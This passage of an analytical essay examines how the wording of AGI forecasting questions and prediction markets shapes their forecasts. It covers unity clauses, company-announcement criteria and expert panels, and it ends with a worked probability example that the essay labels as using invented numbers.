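However, the question on general AI has no Atari task, and its median followed a similar path. It moved from April 2030 to February 2033 between early 2025 and June 2026, then came forward by almost two years after Astra's release. The Atari game can't explain those shifts, but it may explain part of the change in the other question, where the wait fell by about 60% between July and October, compared with about 35% for general AI.

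The remaining possibility is that forecasters doubted anyone would run all four tests on one system. No company needs to show that its model can play a 1984 game, and the contest behind the Turing test requirement no longer exists. Traders on Manifold raised this problem repeatedly. One predicted that no developer would bother to keep SAT questions out of a model's training data "just to satisfy some Metaculus criteria", as the text then required. Another asked what would happen if experts thought a system would pass the Turing test but nobody had tried it. The market's creator answered that he would go by his own judgment and the experts' majority view.

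The creator was betting on No himself because he doubted that industry experts would recognise weak AGI, even though he expected AI to reach it by his own standard.

At the end of 2024, Metaculus's forecast for weakly general AI put only 1.8% of the probability on dates after the start of 2200. That share should have been large if many forecasters had thought that nobody would ever run the tests. They do seem to have expected a delay, since a quarter of the probability in Metaculus's June 2026 forecast was on dates after March 2032.

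By October, after Astra's release, that upper quartile had moved more than two years earlier, to 1 November 2029. The lower quartile, the date with a 25% chance, had moved only seven weeks, from 11 November to 23 September 2026. Forecasters had mainly given up on the late dates. Krug's video may have convinced them that somebody would attempt even the obscure test, or they may have concluded that Astra was good enough.

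The lower quartile is odd because 23 September had probably passed when Metaculus showed it, which would put a quarter of the forecast on past dates. Some forecasters may not have updated their forecasts. Others may have chosen past dates because they thought Astra already qualified. The question resolves to the day someone first publicly described the system, even if the ruling comes later.

This also limits how much the missing test can explain, because a late test delays the recorded date only if the adjudicator decides that the model's abilities weren't public knowledge before the test. Nobody can be sure how the adjudicator will decide, so a forecaster who is certain about Astra's abilities could still reasonably spread their forecast over several years.

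Another Metaculus forecast suggests that the question on general AI measures something besides ability. In October 2026, forecasters expected a superintelligent AI 28.1 months after the first weakly general one. Adding that to the median for weakly general AI puts superintelligence in January 2030, ten months before the median for general AI. In an earlier copy of Anthony's page, the expected interval was 42.2 months, and the same calculation put superintelligence over a year before general AI.

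A superintelligent system should easily pass a multiple-choice test, so forecasters may have added time for someone to equip a robot, organise a two-hour Turing test and persuade the adjudicator. This inference is uncertain because medians don't add up exactly, and only 357 people had forecast the time to superintelligence, against about 1,900 for general AI.

Of the three explanations for the long wait, the missing test seems the most convincing. It affects both questions, unlike the Atari game, and better models don't remove it, whereas they gradually remove the obstacle posed by the unity clause. The medians can't prove this, because forecasters may have changed their views about AI progress in general during 2025, and the people who updated in any given month weren't a random sample.

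### Questions about an announcement

A question can resolve on a company's statement instead of any of the tests. Kalshi has a contract that resolves Yes if OpenAI announces by the end of 2029 that it has achieved AGI. A copy of the listing in the cryptocurrency app Solflare, *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*, gives OpenAI's own statements as the source for the outcome. In April 2026, the prices implied a 15% chance of an announcement before 2027, 26% before 2028 and 44% before 2030.

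Kalshi's contract on whether any company will achieve AGI has stricter wording. According to Solflare's *When will any company achieve AGI?*, a company must "officially" announce that it has achieved, attained, reached or developed AGI. Claims about "AGI-level" or "near-AGI" systems don't count. Even so, the chance of an announcement before 2030 was 71% in June, compared with 44% for OpenAI alone two months earlier. Most of that gap presumably comes from letting more companies qualify.

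Polymarket's contract on whether OpenAI will announce AGI runs to the end of 2026. ClearMarket's tracking page, *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?*, put the chance at 12% in June and noted that the rules draw on several sources without specifying which takes precedence. If OpenAI's press office and the news media disagreed about whether the company had announced AGI, the token holders who vote on disputes would have to decide which to believe.

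None of these contracts has a unity clause. OpenAI could use one model for mathematics, another for speech and a third for robots, and call the result AGI. Its charter defines AGI in the plural, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". An adjudicator would only have to establish what the company had said, not how it built the product.

Traders therefore have to predict what OpenAI will want to say. The Information reported, apparently in late 2025, that prices on Kalshi and Polymarket implied an 11% to 15% chance of an OpenAI announcement in the following year. Prices were still in that range in spring 2026, although the models had improved. At the time of the article, Manifold traders thought AGI itself was as likely to arrive before 2036 as after.

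According to Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era*, OpenAI's contract with Microsoft would have ended certain payments to Microsoft once OpenAI was judged to have reached AGI, and the 2023 agreement reportedly tied AGI to systems that could generate at least $100 billion in profit. On Manifold's *Will OpenAI claim that it has achieved AGI in 2025?*, a trader argued that OpenAI probably couldn't declare AGI for a few years because of this threshold. Another replied that OpenAI "just have to claim it" for the market to resolve Yes. In April 2026 the two companies changed the agreement so that the payments no longer depended on technical progress.

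### "Welcome to the AGI era"

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI president Greg Brockman closed the press briefing on Astra by saying "Welcome to the AGI era". Tech Trenches, citing Axios, reports that he also called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept" and left the judgment to the listeners, adding, "For me personally, I do think we're there."

No is the better answer under the any-company contract, which requires an official and explicit announcement. Brockman gave the last part of his statement as his personal view, and welcoming people to an era isn't the same as stating that OpenAI has achieved AGI. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* points out that OpenAI's launch materials made no formal claim. A trader holding Yes on Kalshi could still argue that a company's president had announced AGI at an official event. The contract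 on OpenAI alone is shorter and leaves a little more room for argument.

Manifold's market on 2025 had much looser wording, counting a claim by "a top OpenAI executive, such as Sam Altman or Greg Brockman". If Brockman had made the same remarks a year earlier, the market's creator could hardly have refused to resolve it Yes, even though Astra and the way OpenAI had built it would have been the same.

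Three days after the briefing, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote on X that Astra had achieved AGI (Roytburg, 2026, *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*). His post wouldn't count under either Kalshi contract, because he doesn't speak for OpenAI and wasn't claiming that Nvidia itself had developed AGI.

Brockman's remarks don't appear to have caused a formal dispute on either exchange. Polymarket's contract was probably still trading four days after the briefing, because the headline of Benzinga's *Jensen Huang Saya AGI Has Arrived* (2026), published on 7 September, refers to what crypto bettors thought OpenAI would announce before 2027.

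### Leaving the decision to experts

The Forecasting Research Institute used a panel of experts, rather than a company's statement, to decide whether AGI exists. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), it reports a median forecast of an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If they do, the median expert expects that agreement in 2050. A comparison with Metaculus needs to account for this condition. Half of 80% is 40%, so the forecast implies roughly a 40% chance of agreement by 2050.

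The institute's definition requires AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Different systems could meet this standard in different occupations, and unless the full definition forbids this, each panel member would have to decide whether such a collection of systems is an AGI. A forecaster has to predict those opinions as well as the technology.

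Gary Marcus, a scientist and critic of generative AI, and Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, bet at 10:1 odds on whether AI would be able to do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. The tasks include writing legal briefs, biographies without invented facts, large computer programs and Oscar-calibre screenplays, and making Nobel-calibre discoveries. Marcus and Brundage left the decision to judges.

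The bet has no obvious unity clause. One reader suggested that a specialised system such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, could make the scientific discovery. Another thought that a "reality interrogation wrapper", scaffolding that checks a language model's answers before anyone sees them, might be enough for the biographies and legal briefs. If the judges accepted both, Brundage could win the bet even if no single system could do both jobs.

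Another reader complained that the terms don't mention repeatability, so a single lucky brief might count. When asked about ambiguous films, Marcus replied that the judges had "broad discretion", which they could presumably use here too. They might reject a legal brief picked from a thousand attempts, or decide that a protein-prediction system isn't what the two men had in mind.

The stakes are weak evidence of how likely success is. At 10:1, the side risking the smaller amount breaks even if it wins one time in eleven (about 9%), but people often accept a bet because they think their chance of winning is well above break-even, and they may also want publicity for their views. Metaculus and Manifold both opened questions on who would win, and those forecasts would be a better guide.

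| Question | May different systems do different tasks? | Who decides | Latest known forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | No | Metaculus; the author and two experts if people disagree | Median September 2027 (October 2026) |
| Metaculus, general AI | No | Metaculus, or a committee of the author and two experts | Median November 2030 (October 2026) |
| Kalshi, OpenAI | Yes, if OpenAI calls them AGI | Kalshi, from OpenAI's statements | 44% before 2030 (April 2026) |
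| Kalshi, any company | Yes, if the company calls them AGI | Kalshi | 71% before 2030 (June 2026) |
| Polymarket, OpenAI | Yes, if OpenAI calls them AGI | Token holders, if someone keeps disputing | 12% before 2027 (June 2026) |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Probably up to the panel | Majority of the panel | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| Marcus–Brundage bet | Apparently | Judges with broad discretion | Bet at 10:1 |

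### Why the gaps don't measure the unity clause

In June 2026, forecasters on Metaculus gave a 25% chance that a general AI system would appear by 20 March 2029. In the same month, the Kalshi price implied a 64% chance that some company would announce AGI before 2029. The Metaculus question has a unity clause and the Kalshi question doesn't, but the clause may not account for the whole gap of about 40 points, because the Kalshi question also asks about a company's announcement rather than the appearance of a system.

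But the Metaculus question also requires the system to assemble a model car and pass a two-hour interrogation, while the Kalshi question only requires a company to publish a statement. The two sites also have different participants, and only those on Kalshi risk money. Kalshi has to check a statement, while Metaculus may have to judge whether the tests were well designed. Any of these differences could account for the gap, and the two numbers aren't enough to determine how much each contributes.

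The two Metaculus questions make a slightly cleaner comparison because they share a website, a unity clause and probably many forecasters. Their medians were about 56 months apart in June 2026 and 38 months apart in October. The shared clause can't explain much of the gap by itself, although it may be harder to satisfy when one of the tasks needs a robot. The gap mostly reflects how much harder the tests for general AI are.

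The 39-day delay in the Pokémon market is a more direct measurement, but it came from a rule on mid-run changes to the harness.

To isolate the effect of wording, a survey has to assign different versions of a question to respondents at random. AI Impacts, a research group that surveys AI researchers, has done this with two descriptions of human-level AI. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports the answers of 2,778 researchers to the group's 2023 survey. Some estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and others estimated when machines would be able to do the same for every *occupation*.

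The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task by 2047 and every occupation by 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the date for occupations shouldn't be later, yet it was 69 years later. The researchers who answered about occupations had first considered several particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, which may have made the difficulties more vivid. Even so, the experiment shows that a different framing can move a forecast by decades when the event is nearly the same.

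Comparing the two versions doesn't show how requiring a single machine to do everything would affect forecasts, because both refer to "machines" and neither has that requirement. A survey could test this by giving half of its respondents the Metaculus criteria as written and the other half the same criteria without the word "unified" and its explanation. Nobody appears to have done so.

AI forecasters could make such an experiment easier, since a researcher can give the same system both versions. But their answers might not reveal much about people. The Forecasting Research Institute also found that AI systems from about a year earlier did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. Forecasters need that kind of conditional reasoning to account for a clause that matters only if some systems can already pass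 the tests separately.

### An invented example

A forecaster can estimate the effect of a unity clause without an experiment by dividing the forecast into steps. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a question has several tests, a unity clause and a deadline two years away, and a forecaster believes the following:

- There is a 95% chance that some systems will be able to pass all the tests between them.
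- If so, there is an 85% chance that a single system will be able to pass them all.
- If one can, there is a 50% chance that someone will run the full set of tests and publish the results.
- If someone does, there is an 80% chance that the adjudicator will accept them.

The chance that the question resolves Yes is the product of the four:

$$0.95\times0.85\times0.50\times0.80\approx0.32$$

A forecaster who is nearly certain about the technology should therefore still bet on No. Removing the unity step gives 0.95 × 0.50 × 0.80 = 0.38, so the clause lowers the probability by about six percentage points. Removing the need for a published test instead would double the original probability to about 65%, provided the adjudicator was as willing to accept other evidence, such as a developer's statement.

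These chances can also be turned into dates. If the chance per month is constant and the chance of success within 24 months is *P*, the median wait in months is

$$24\times\frac{\ln 2}{-\ln(1-P)}$$

| Version of the question | Chance within two years | Median wait |
|---|---|---|
| All four steps | 32% | 43 months |
| No unity step | 38% | 35 months |
| No unity step, and testing and acceptance become easier | 51% | 23 months |
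| Unity step, but no published test needed | 65% | 16 months |

The third row is included because removing a clause can also change the later steps. Without a unity clause, a researcher could combine published results for different models instead of rerunning every test, and the adjudicator would have one less thing to question. This row uses an assumed rise in the chance of a published test from 50% to 60%, and in the chance of acceptance from 80% to 90%. With these values, the clause adds 20 months to the wait, compared with eight when the other steps stay fixed.

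The result depends heavily on the 85% chance that one system would do everything. In 2020 a forecaster might have put that chance much lower. At 40%, with the other numbers unchanged, the chance of a Yes is 15%, and removing the unity clause raises it to 38%. As models become more general, the same clause can go from more than halving a reasonable forecast to lowering it only slightly.
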